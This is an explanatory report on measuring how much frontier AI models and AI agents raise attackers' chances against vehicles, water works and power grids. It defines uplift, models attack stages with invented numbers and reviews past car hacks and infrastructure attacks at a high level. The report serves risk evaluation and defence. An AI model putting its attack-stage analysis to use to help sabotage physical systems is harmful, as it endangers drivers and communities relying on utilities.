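# How much AI helps attackers of vehicles, industrial plants and other physical systems, and how to test it

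## Attacks on physical systems and the meaning of uplift

A cyber-physical system is a machine or plant in which networked computers control physical behaviour, such as a modern car, water works, power grid or factory. An attacker who breaks into an office network can steal files or lock them up, but one who breaks into a cyber-physical system and knows enough about it can also start a pump, open a valve or apply a brake. Such attacks are older than today's AI, but frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) can now do a good deal of the computer work involved, either by advising a person or by acting on their own. Researchers call what this adds to an attacker's chances "uplift", though they don't all mean the same thing by it. Defining uplift for physical targets requires some knowledge of the obstacles an attacker faces.

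### Control loops

In a small water works that adds chlorine to drinking water, a sensor measures the chlorine in the outgoing pipe and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer. The PLC compares the reading with a set point, the level the engineers want, and speeds up or slows down a dosing pump. The sensor then takes a new reading and the process repeats, forming a control loop. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the device that acts on the process (here the pump) an actuator in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A real plant has many such loops, some of which feed set points to others, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

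An operator watches the readings on a screen and can change the set point or take over by hand. A separate safety system brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. At the water works, it might cut power to the dosing pump when chlorine climbs too high, whatever the PLC commands. Engineers traditionally kept safety systems physically apart from the controls, but some modern designs let the two communicate. Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, warned that putting both on one network greatly reduces an attacker's work.

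A car on cruise control has the same parts. Wheel sensors measure speed, a small computer compares it with the speed the driver chose, and the engine or brakes respond. The readings and commands travel over the in-vehicle network, the wiring and messages the car's small computers use to exchange data. The driver is the operator, and the dashboard is the operator's screen. Touching the brake pedal cancels cruise control, and in most cars the pedal still works the brakes if the electronics fail.

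The big difference between the two is how much time people have to respond. Water takes minutes or hours to move through pipes and tanks, so staff have a chance to notice a problem and step in, whereas a driver at motorway speed may have only a second or two. In either case, the human and the safety system may still counter an attacker who has taken over the controller.

### Operational technology and office IT

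Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. It resembles office IT more every year as plant owners replace isolated, proprietary systems with ordinary computers and network connections, but the priorities remain different. The table summarizes NIST's comparison of the two.

| | Office IT | OT |
|---|---|---|
| First concern | Keeping data confidential and correct | Human safety, then the process itself |
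| Downtime | Often tolerable; staff can reboot | Often unacceptable; owners plan outages days or weeks ahead |
| Software updates | Prompt, often automatic | Slow, after testing by vendor and owner; some systems no longer get any |
| Working life | 3 to 5 years | 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer |
| Room for added security software | Usually enough | Often too little memory and computing power |

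Cars don't fit the right-hand column perfectly, because some manufacturers now send updates over the air, but they also have long lives, and safety is a priority for them too.

These differences help attackers in some ways and hinder them in others. A known flaw that an office would fix within weeks can stay open for years in a plant that cannot stop to install the fix. Some old equipment also lacks basics such as encryption or password protection. But most hackers are unfamiliar with the equipment, and every installation is a little different. Assante and Lee thought well-designed industrial networks were easier to defend than office ones, in part because an attacker who wants a particular physical effect has to understand the process and the engineering choices behind it. That argument depends on engineering knowledge being scarce among attackers, so it is one of the first things to re-examine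 now that a language model can explain how a plant works to anyone who asks.

### The five attack stages

Assante and Lee split a campaign against an industrial plant into two parts. The first is an intrusion that looks much like ordinary espionage. In the second the attacker develops a capability for that specific plant, tests it and finally uses it against the process. Dividing their scheme more finely, and stretching it to cover vehicles, gives five attack stages:

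1. Choosing and finding a target. The attacker settles on a water works, or a model of car, and learns what equipment it contains.
2. Reaching its control network. At the water works this often means getting into the office network and from there into the OT. With the car it means getting messages onto the in-vehicle network.
3. Finding flaws and building tools. The attacker works out where this particular equipment is weak and prepares software to match.
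4. Manipulating the process. The chlorine level or the car's speed changes in the way the attacker intended.
5. Sustaining harm. The change lasts long enough to injure someone or break something, although operators, drivers and safety systems push back.

Real campaigns don't always go through every stage in order. Attackers can start building tools before they reach any of the target's systems. Assante and Lee expected this work to happen mostly where the defender can't see it, sometimes long after the first break-in. Attackers can also skip most of the intrusion if the owner has connected control equipment directly to the internet.

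The number of stages that matter also depends on the attacker's aim. According to Assante and Lee, knocking a control system offline is much easier than steering the process to a chosen result. An attacker who wants to put a water works out of action for an afternoon may never need detailed knowledge of its chemistry, but one who wants unsafe water to reach households has to get through all five stages. The claim "AI helps people attack water plants" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies the stage and the outcome. The claim that models make OT more visible to intruders, for instance, concerns only the early stages.

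### Defining uplift

For a stated attacker, a stated target and a stated outcome, uplift is a difference between two probabilities:

U = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

If a technician with some hacking experience has a 2% chance of succeeding unaided and a 5% chance with a model's help, the uplift is 3 percentage points. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) also subtracts the risk without an AI assistant from the risk with one, and it makes the chance of success depend on how long the attacker keeps trying. Without a fixed time limit, the comparison can give almost any result, because an unaided attacker may manage in a year what an aided one does in a week.

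*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) measures uplift as a ratio instead of a difference. It defines "efficacy uplift" as the expected probability of success with AI divided by the baseline probability. The technician's uplift is then 2.5, but so is that of an attacker who goes from 0.002% to 0.005%, an increase few people would worry about. Publishing both probabilities solves this problem, since a ratio alone hides how small the numbers are and a difference alone can hide that a rare event has become several times more common. The ratio is also undefined when the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the controls of a uranium plant, which they assume does not happen today.

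Uplift can also be negative. In two of the nine attack scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, expected losses fell when attackers used the AI of late 2025. The estimates for those two scenarios came from language models playing cybersecurity experts, and the losses fell partly because these models predicted that the tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The team suspected that some of the drop came from how the language models handled uncertainty. The result is weak evidence about spies or extortionists, but it shows why a study should allow for negative uplift.

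Organisations also use "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Security Institute has tied it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next. A developer could therefore report "no significant uplift" over its previous model even if that model already helped attackers a great deal.

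Measured uplift also depends on the comparison group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes trials that compare AI assistance with existing resources such as search engines. Murray and colleagues used a baseline in which AI is of negligible use to attackers, drawing on data mostly from the preceding two or three years. That baseline is becoming less realistic. In a trial, people assigned to work without AI may quietly use it anyway, which makes the measured difference smaller than the true one.

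#### Time, cost and the number of attackers

AI can change more than whether an attack succeeds within a fixed time. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) separates "capability uplift", where more people become able to mount sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", where attacks become faster and more numerous. It proposes measuring, at each expensive step of an attack, how long the task takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill it still requires and how easily the attacker can repeat it on other targets. The paper argues that some steps have been so slow and expensive that only well-funded groups attempted them, and that the main danger is AI making those steps cheap.

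Suppose an expert needs six months to prepare an attack on one plant and would succeed with or without a model. If uplift is measured by success within a year, the model provides none. But if the model cuts preparation to two weeks, the expert can prepare attacks on thirteen plants in the six months that one used to take. Murray and colleagues measure this effect with "volume uplift", which is the number of attackers times the attempts each makes per year with AI, divided by the same product without AI.

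It is harder to count capable attackers than to measure how long they take. In misuse data from Anthropic, the share of actors rated medium or high risk rose from 33% in the first half of the study window to 56% in the second, and the most technically sophisticated actors were no longer the only ones working across a whole attack. These figures cover people Anthropic studied, rated by what they tried to do with its models. They are a good indication of the trend, but they don't measure how many people could successfully attack a water works.

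### Assistance and autonomy

A model can help a human attacker, or it can run as an agent, which is software that plans steps, uses tools and acts on the results with little or no human direction. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' safety frameworks set separate warning thresholds for significant help to people with little expertise and for attacks that an AI system carries out from end to end.

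The two need different tests. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define human uplift studies as those that use randomised trials or similar methods to measure how AI access affects human performance. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a trial, commissioned by the UK institute, in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants mostly struggled even with AI, and the uplift was not statistically significant. Almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

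A RAND follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), compared AI agents with those human participants. It concluded that the AI of April 2026 makes offensive skills far more widely available than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. The models were also newer, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change came from better models and how much from removing the struggling human from the process. It does show that a trial of assisted novices can badly understate what novices can get done once they can hand the job over to an agent.

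The definition of uplift still applies when an agent carries out the attack. "Success with AI" is then the chance that the stated attacker succeeds after launching the agent and leaving it to work. With physical targets, a person may still have to obtain equipment for testing or be near a vehicle, even if the agent is excellent at the stages done on a computer. A test report should therefore record what the human did at each stage as well as whether the attack worked.

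### Multiplying along the chain

An attacker who must get through every stage succeeds overall with a probability equal to the product of the stage probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the attacker has already got through the one before:

P(success) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 2) × P(4 | 3) × P(5 | 4)

The bar means "given". Murray and colleagues use a formula of this form, but replace the five stages with up to fourteen attacker tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking behaviour. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), calculates risk by multiplying how often someone starts an attack, the probability that the whole sequence succeeds (which the chain formula gives), and the harm that follows.

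The numbers below are invented. They describe one moderately skilled attacker and one well-run water works.

| Attack stage | No AI | AI helps early | AI helps late | AI helps both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and finding a target | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reaching its control network | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Finding flaws and building tools | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Manipulating the process | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
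| Sustaining harm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Whole attack | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

Without AI, the attack succeeds once in 5,000 tries. In the second column, AI makes the attacker four times as likely to reach the control network, a large gain of 60 percentage points at that stage. The whole attack then succeeds once in 1,250 tries, also four times as often. But the uplift is only 0.06 percentage points, because 98 out of 100 attackers who get as far as the process still fail to manipulate it.

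An attack's chance of success is the product of its stages' success probabilities, so a stage's importance depends on how low its probability is, not on how late it comes. A stage at 0.50 can at most double, but a stage at 0.02 can in principle rise fiftyfold. While that stage stays at 0.02, the whole attack can succeed at most once in fifty tries on average, even if AI perfects every other stage.

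The last column is the most worrying because, once manipulation has risen to 0.20, the same improvement in reaching the network raises the total from 0.002 to 0.008, ten times the absolute gain it brought before. Early-stage progress that looks harmless today can therefore matter much more once the bottleneck eases. Tests on real controllers provide the best evidence of whether real attackers face a bottleneck like the one in this invented example.

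### What the product leaves out

This calculation treats an attack as a single try. Across a thousand independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18% at the no-AI rate and about 55% at the "helps early" rate, so the uplift that looked negligible for one attempt is large for a country with many waterworks. Retries within a stage also matter, since fifty independent tries at a stage with a 2% chance of success per try give an attacker a 64% chance of getting through.

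Those figures depend heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. *An Example Safety Case* lists this assumption, but it is shaky for physical targets. An attacker who failed because of a misunderstanding about the process will probably fail the same way next time, and staff who have seen one strange event will be watching for another. Practising on a copy of the equipment avoids alerting staff, and AI feedback might make repeated mistakes less likely. I would not expect a single multiplier to cover both problems.

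Stages also depend on one another. Each factor in the formula assumes success at the stage before, but people who fill it in often estimate each stage separately and multiply the results as if they were independent. This can produce a large error. If one attacker in ten is skilled and passes each of two stages with probability 0.9, while the other nine pass each with probability 0.02, the average pass rate at either stage is about 0.11, and multiplying the averages gives 0.012. The true share who pass both is 0.081, seven times higher, because the attackers who pass the first stage are mostly the skilled ones, who are likely to pass the second too. This is why uplift is defined for a particular attacker instead of an average one. Partial success causes a similar problem. Murray and colleagues count each step as passed or failed, but acknowledge that a sloppy break-in that technically works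 can still spoil a later step.

Finally, the product assumes a fixed target, but attackers can choose their targets. If a plant neighbouring the invented water works has left its control equipment open to the internet, an attacker is certain to reach its network. The attacker's overall chance there is 0.001 without any AI, which is higher than the 0.0008 at the well-run plant with AI's early help. A model that is good at finding the exposed plant may therefore help the attacker more than one that is good at breaking in, and a test against a single fixed target would miss this.

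Attackers can also move the other way, towards bigger targets that used to seem out of reach. Murray and colleagues looked for this "target uplift" by modelling sabotage of small and large infrastructure facilities. They estimated that AI drew relatively more attackers to the large facilities, but that the number of successful attacks per year grew less there than at the small ones. These estimates again come from language models used in place of experts, and the modelling leaves out any new defences that owners might adopt in response.

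## What it took to hack vehicles before AI assistance

Measuring uplift requires knowing roughly how well attackers would do without AI. Nobody knows how often attempts to hack vehicles succeed, because researchers publish the attacks that worked and seldom mention the ones they gave up on. But they often report who took part, how long the work took and what access they needed, which is enough for a rough baseline.

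### The university experiments

In 2010, eleven researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego connected a computer to the internal network of an ordinary car and found they could apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. Critics pointed out that an attacker with enough access to connect a computer inside the car could also cut the brake lines.

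A year later, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues answered the critics in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* by taking over the same kind of car without touching it. The paper had ten authors, most of them from the first team. They had two equivalent cars to experiment on, the device dealers use to service that make, and spare parts to replace the small computers that failed attempts kept ruining.

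The team rated the effort needed to develop each attack. It rated attacks through a dealership's service equipment as low effort, short-range wireless attacks as slightly higher, and attacks over the mobile phone network as "medium-high". The phone attacks were so demanding partly because they required signal-processing skills that software reverse engineers don't usually have. They also had by far the longest range. In one test, two cars more than 1,000 miles apart responded to a single command. For safety, the command only made their audio systems chime.

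Using a finished attack took much less skill than building it. Checkoway and colleagues showed that a skilled attacker could remotely unlock and start the car so that an unskilled accomplice could drive it away. In their demonstration, the accomplice drove only forward and backward because the team didn't want to break the steering lock. The number of people who could develop such an attack would therefore be a poor estimate of how many could use one.

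The researchers reported the attack to General Motors (GM), the car's maker, in spring 2010. According to the magazine WIRED, GM first tried to block the attack on the phone network, but the researchers got past the block for television programmes in 2012 and 2014. The company sent a software update to millions of vehicles between November 2014 and early 2015, nearly five years after the warning. Checkoway estimated that several million vulnerable vehicles had still been on the road.

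GM said that in 2010 it was not organised to handle such a problem. The structure of the industry made things worse, because carmakers bought many components as finished products and often had no access to the source code. Checkoway and colleagues found that nearly all the flaws lay where one company's software met another's, and a carmaker without the code would struggle to check there.

### The Jeep and the recall

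Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, two professional security researchers, did to a 2014 Jeep Cherokee what the universities had done to the GM car, and they named the model. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes the result as the culmination of three years of research, which included work on two earlier cars under grants from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Fortune (2015) reported that they had spent about a year on internet-connected vehicles. Both had day jobs in security, so three years each is probably an upper limit on the labour.

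They also chose a favourable target. In 2014 they compared the designs of many vehicles on paper and picked out three, including the Jeep, that seemed to have few barriers between the outside world and the parts that move the car. The Jeep also fitted their budget. Their effort is therefore a guide to how much work it took to hack an easy car at the time, and a typical one may have taken more.

Getting into the Jeep's entertainment system did not by itself give the researchers control of the brakes or steering. That took further stages of work, and even then their control was limited. *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (CERT Coordination Center, 2015) repeats WIRED's account that they could cut the engine or disable the brakes at lower speeds, and could turn the wheel only in reverse. *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* (Miller, 2019) reports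 that further research let them steer and brake at speed.

Miller doubts that he and Valasek would have gone on to the physical controls if the Jeep had used code signing, a check that new software comes from the maker, at one particular point. They would have published only a break-in to the entertainment system. That one defence could have kept a capable team out of the last two attack stages, at least for a while.

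Valasek and Miller first reported a flaw to Fiat Chrysler in October 2014, and the company released a patch nine months later, on 16 July 2015. WIRED published the story on 21 July. Within days, the phone network blocked the long-range attack route and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Fox News called it the first recall prompted by hacking. The 2015 paper estimated that hundreds of thousands of vehicles were vulnerable, but Miller later wrote that the pair could have reached any of the 1.4 million recalled vehicles.

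Repairing the cars took much longer than announcing the recall. According to *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company had dealt with 38% of them by October 2015, 68% by January 2016 and almost 99% by July 2017. In the meantime, the network block protected the remaining cars from long-range attack.

### Tesla

Keen Security Lab's *Car Hacking Research* (2016) reports that a team at the Chinese company Tencent spent "several months" working on the Tesla Model S. The team remotely took control of an unmodified car, both parked and moving, and a video shows them applying the brakes from a distance. The technical paper that Miller cites for this attack has three authors.

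The attack had a shorter reach than the one on the Jeep. In Fortune's *Tesla Fixes Security Bugs After Claims of Model S ‘White Hat’ Hack* (2016), Tesla says it worked only if the car's web browser was in use and the car was near a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot. Tesla called the risk to customers very low. It had an interest in saying so, but an attacker who has to be near each victim is more limited than one who can work from another state. Tesla updated its cars over the air within ten days of learning of the flaws.

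Tesla also added code signing, the defence that Miller had found missing in the Jeep. The same lab beat it in less than a year, by July 2017. Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) describes a second complete remote attack on Tesla's then-latest software, which again reached several of the car's computers at once. A team new to cars might have needed much longer, or given up, as Miller thinks he would have.

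Miller was disappointed that, after he and Valasek had released more than 300 pages of papers and all their tools, only Keen Security Lab seemed to be producing similar work. He blamed a large barrier to entry. If he was right, experience with vehicles was scarcer than published knowledge about them, and it is hard to say how much of that experience an AI model could replace.

### Makers' web services

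In 2024 researchers got control of far more cars, with far less specialised equipment, through the makers' websites. Carmakers now let owners unlock, start or locate a car from a phone, so a company server can send those commands to any connected vehicle. Someone who takes over the server's functions doesn't need to know how the car works inside.

*Hacking Kia cars made after 2013 using just their license plate* (Paganini, 2024) reports that a team of four found flaws in Kia's dealer website that affected cars made after 2013. Curry, a member of the team, writes in *Hacking Kia* that they found the flaws on 11 June 2024 and that an attack took about 30 seconds per car. An attacker needed only a car's number plate to target it. Kia fixed the problem in about two months, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Get Keys to Any Kia With Just A License Plate*.

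That November Curry and one colleague found a similar problem in Subaru's Starlink service. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* reports that it exposed every vehicle and customer account in the service's US, Canadian and Japanese markets. The two could start, stop, lock, unlock and locate cars, and retrieve a year of past locations accurate to within five metres. Security Affairs' *Subaru Starlink flaw allowed experts to remotely hack cars* reports that Subaru fixed the problem within 24 hours of hearing about it.

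Both teams could send the commands that the carmakers offered over the internet, but could not control the brakes or steering. Those commands are useful to a thief or a stalker but much less useful to someone who wants to cause a crash. The attacks took ordinary website security skills, which many more people have than know how to reverse-engineer a car's computers.

### Pwn2Own Automotive

Pwn2Own Automotive, a contest held in Tokyo every January since 2024, pays researchers to break into vehicle equipment. Individuals and small teams prepare their attacks in advance and have a few minutes to show that they work. Most targets are entertainment units and electric car chargers on a bench, and contestants are often close enough to connect by cable or short-range radio. The organiser reports the flaws to the manufacturers, who normally have 90 days to fix them before the details become public.

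Contestants revealed 49 previously unknown flaws in 2024, 49 in 2025 and 76 in 2026. They won about $1.32 million, $886,000 and $1.05 million in those years, so the average payment per flaw fell from roughly $27,000 to $18,000 and then $14,000. The mix of targets and the prize rules also affect this average, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that flaws became easier to find. By 2026 contestants could also use capable AI models, which makes that year a poor baseline for unaided work.

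The contests show that entrants keep finding flaws in vehicle components when offered money. They provide little evidence about the later stages of an attack, because an entry succeeds once it breaks into the component, without having to steer a moving car.

The table puts the cases side by side. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Case | Team | Time spent | Physical access during the attack | Vehicles in reach | Maker's response |
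|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM car, 2010 | 11 authors | – | Yes | One at a time | – |
| GM car, 2011 | 10 authors | Several years, with the 2010 work and later demonstrations | None by the phone route | Several million | Full fix after nearly five years |
| Jeep, 2015 | 2 people | Up to three years, including earlier cars | None | Hundreds of thousands to 1.4 million | Patch nine months after first report, then recall |
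| Tesla, 2016 | 3 authors | Several months | None, but close to the car | Several versions of the Model S | Fix within 10 days |
| Tesla, 2017 | Same lab | Under a year since the first attack | None | Several models | Fix over the air in July |
| Kia, 2024 | 4 people | –; then 30 seconds per car | None | Cars made after 2013 with the right hardware | Fix in about two months |
| Subaru, 2024 | 2 people | – | None | All connected cars in three countries | Fix within 24 hours |
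| Pwn2Own Automotive, 2024–2026 | Individuals and small teams | –; then minutes on stage | Often | Varies by component | Normally 90 days to fix |

### What criminals have done

Criminals have mostly targeted cars for money, and they have had easier ways to get it than taking control of the brakes. InsideEVs mentions 5 million vehicles on the market without immobilisers, the electronic locks that keep an engine from starting without the right key. Thieves target these cars in person. Checkoway and colleagues had expected theft and spying to be the practical motives for hacking cars. They imagined a thief who remotely broke into thousands of cars, sold their locations to other thieves and unlocked the doors for them. Attacks like the one on Kia's website could have supported that business.

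The most expensive cyberattack on a carmaker so far required no access to cars. At the end of August 2025, intruders broke into the business IT of Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, and the company shut down its systems to contain them. Production stopped for about five weeks, and the company said some of its data was affected. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades the severity of cyberattacks, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, many of them suppliers.

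In terms of the five attack stages, the intruders stopped a physical process without manipulating it. A modern factory can't build cars if it can't order or track parts. A halt is expensive but much safer than a machine doing something dangerous. An AI model that helps attackers break into office networks could therefore raise the risk to car production a good deal without making it easier for anyone to cause a crash.

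No source cited here documents a malicious remote attack on the brakes, steering or engine of a moving car. In 2011, Checkoway and colleagues knew of no real-world attacks. When the US regulator, NHTSA, opened its inquiry into the Jeep recall, its *ODI Resume* (2015) listed no complaints, crashes or injuries from the agency's own records and did not yet include the manufacturer's figures. Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no real-world hack of any of its vehicles. Stefan Savage, who led the San Diego team, told WIRED that he had seen no sign of anyone else using the GM attack in the five years it remained possible, although he acknowledged that a state could have done so secretly.

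These statements are old, and the lack of reported attacks doesn't prove that none happened. Miller writes that the Jeep attack left almost no forensic traces. He and Valasek attacked their car hundreds of times, and it never alerted the manufacturer. An investigator looking at a single crash might have found no sign of an attack. But a campaign against many cars would be much harder to miss, so I am fairly confident that mass attacks of this kind had not happened by then.

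### UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434

For most of this period, carmakers in most countries could sell a car without showing anyone that it was hard to hack. UN Regulation 155, which took effect in 2021, changed that in the countries that apply it, including the EU members and Japan. A carmaker must run an audited system for managing cyber risk that covers its suppliers and every stage from design to cars already on the road. Authorities also check each new vehicle type before approving it for sale. Afterwards, the carmaker must watch for attacks, respond to them and report to the authority at least once a year. The EU applied the rule to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024.

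ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021, describes how to do much of this work. It is voluntary, but makers commonly use it to show that they meet the regulation. Engineers who follow it list the ways someone could attack a component, then rate the possible damage and how feasible each attack is. One of its methods for rating feasibility uses five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the component, opportunity for access, and equipment.

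That list is a reasonable summary of what the teams above needed. AI could plausibly reduce the first three items a great deal and the last two much less. A carmaker that rated an attack as infeasible in 2021 because it needed months of expert work may have to rate it again, even though the car has not changed.

Cars sold before the rules took effect stay on the road for many years, and the United States does not apply the UN regulation. Approval of a vehicle type also does little to keep a factory's office systems running. It is difficult to tell how much harder the regulation has made hacking. The contest figures are not a reliable measure of this, because they depend heavily on which devices the organisers choose.

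### Costly and cheap stages

Cars differ from industrial plants in one way that matters a great deal for cost, which is that makers build them in large numbers of near-identical copies. The average effort per car is

effort per car = F / n + c

where F is the one-off effort of developing the attack, n is the number of cars attacked and c is the extra effort for each car. If Miller and Valasek had each worked full time for three years, F would be six person-years, or about 12,000 hours. Spread over 1.4 million cars, that is about half a minute each. Somebody who wants to harm one particular driver gets no such discount and has to pay the full 12,000 hours.

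The maker's response limits n. An attacker who found the GM flaw in 2010 would have had almost five years to use it, while Subaru fixed its flaw within a day of learning about it. Both periods start when researchers reported the problem, which a criminal wouldn't do, so detection matters at least as much as speed of repair. The Jeep had no way to detect an attack.

Choosing a target took little effort. Miller and Valasek did it largely by comparing designs, and in the Kia case a number plate was enough to select a victim. The effort needed to reach the in-vehicle network ranged from plugging in a cable to one of the hardest tasks in the 2011 study. The web attackers avoided that work by using only the commands a manufacturer already offered.

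Every attack that reached the brakes remotely took months or years of expert work to find flaws and build tools. The researchers also needed vehicles or parts they could afford to break. AI seems most likely to reduce the work at this stage, so tests of models on vehicle data and software deserve attention. Manipulating the car also took a lot of work. Even with access to the network, the Jeep team had to learn by experiment which commands worked and at what speeds.

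Nobody has measured how much effort it takes to keep causing harm, because researchers had good reason to stop before anyone got hurt. Miller and Valasek came closest to testing this when they disabled the Jeep's transmission while a WIRED reporter was driving. The reporter restored it by stopping and restarting the car, but he knew he was taking part in a demonstration.

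## What it took to disrupt industrial plants and utilities

Attackers have repeatedly cut off power, heat and water by hacking industrial plants, so the baseline for plants and utilities comes more from real attacks than from demonstrations. An attack designed around the process at one plant seldom works at another, so attackers usually can't spread the work of developing it over many targets, as car hackers can.

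An attacker can avoid this problem by ignoring the process and targeting what plants have in common, such as a popular brand of controller that owners have left open to the internet. Recorded attacks divide roughly along these lines into bespoke attacks, in which the attacker prepares to cause a particular effect at a particular site, and opportunistic attacks, in which the attacker does whatever is easy at whichever sites they find.

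### Bespoke attacks

Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, broke centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz while operators saw normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted responsibility. The security company Symantec estimated in 2011 that the software took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. Symantec later traced an early version to at least 2007, so the whole effort lasted longer than that.

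The attackers also had to know what equipment Natanz contained and how its centrifuges behaved, and they almost certainly practised on copies of the equipment. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems engineer who analysed Stuxnet, estimated that more than half the development cost went into hiding the attack. Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service around the start of 2010, and analysts have linked most of that loss to Stuxnet. Iran replaced them within months, so even this attack, the most elaborate on record, mainly delayed its target.

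The attack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015 needed less engineering. Intruders took over the control systems of three electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Staff restored power by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. The attackers had also ruined some communications equipment, so the companies ran parts of their grids manually for months. In a 2016 analysis, Assante, Lee and a colleague concluded that the intruders had spent six months or more inside the companies' computer networks. They considered patient reconnaissance the attackers' greatest strength, ahead of their tools or technical expertise.

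A year later, attackers hit a transmission substation near Kyiv with software that could operate breakers by itself. About a fifth of the capital's electricity demand went unmet for roughly an hour, which was less disruption than the first attack had caused. Dragos, an industrial security company, argued in 2019 that the blackout was only the first part of the plan. In its reconstruction, the attackers also tried to disable protective devices so that equipment would be damaged when staff restored the power, but mistakes in their software prevented this.

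In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The security company FireEye found that the attackers had been in the plant's networks for almost a year before they reached the computer that engineers used to program the safety system. They also had to understand specialised safety controllers that few people outside the industry handle, which suggests they had some to practise on. FireEye linked the operation to a Russian state research institute, and in 2022 the US Justice Department unsealed charges against an employee of the institute.

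The attackers never got to use their access for whatever they had planned. Their software twice caused the plant to shut down safely, in June and August 2017, without hurting anyone. The second shutdown led investigators to the software. The attack's failure was fortunate, because someone who controls a safety system could in principle prevent it from stopping a fire or a release of toxic gas. It also shows that a well-funded team with a year's access can still get the last steps wrong.

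These four attacks are too few to estimate a success rate from. The list may also be incomplete, because a precise attack mistaken for an accident would not appear in any public record. Stuxnet went undetected for a long time, and the first Triton shutdown looked like an ordinary equipment fault.

### Opportunistic attacks

On 25 November 2023, a group calling itself the Cyber Av3ngers reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line near Pittsburgh. Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems* describes the attack as part of a global and probably opportunistic campaign. The victims had little in common except the brand of their controllers. US agencies link the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and count at least 75 compromised devices.

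In January 2024, attackers used software that Dragos named FrostyGoop to interfere with heating controllers in the Ukrainian city of Lviv. More than 600 apartment buildings went without heat for almost two days in freezing weather. The software was simple. It sent ordinary commands that the controllers accepted without checking who had sent them. But Dragos thought the attackers had probably first got into the heating company's network nine months earlier.

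#### The 2026 campaigns in the United States

Hackers affiliated with Iran had been disrupting industrial controllers in the United States since at least March 2026, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory of 7 April from the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE and CNMF. (CISA is the US cybersecurity agency and the EPA oversees drinking water.) The victims included water works, energy companies and local governments. The hackers reached controllers that owners had connected to the internet without enough protection, then tampered with the controllers' programs and the data on operators' screens. In a few cases this disrupted operations and cost the victims money. The agencies thought the campaign had escalated because of Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel.

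A larger wave followed at the end of July. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice from 30 July, reports incidents at water utilities in at least seven states within four days. Attackers locked operators out of their controllers, and some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding. A loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA reported that the attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

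CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) calls this the first federal figure for the wave. The count includes systems that the attackers failed to break into and may include several systems at one utility, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026), which also reports that the attacks caused no confirmed widespread contamination of drinking water. The affected utilities were in at least a dozen states, and more than 30 of the systems were in Minnesota.

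Recovery was often quick. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026) reports that workers in Braham, Minnesota, noticed a malfunctioning well, isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Residents never lost water, because the town's tower usually holds enough water for two days. Plymouth, a larger city, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. It disconnected them and switched to manual operation until it had dealt with the breach.

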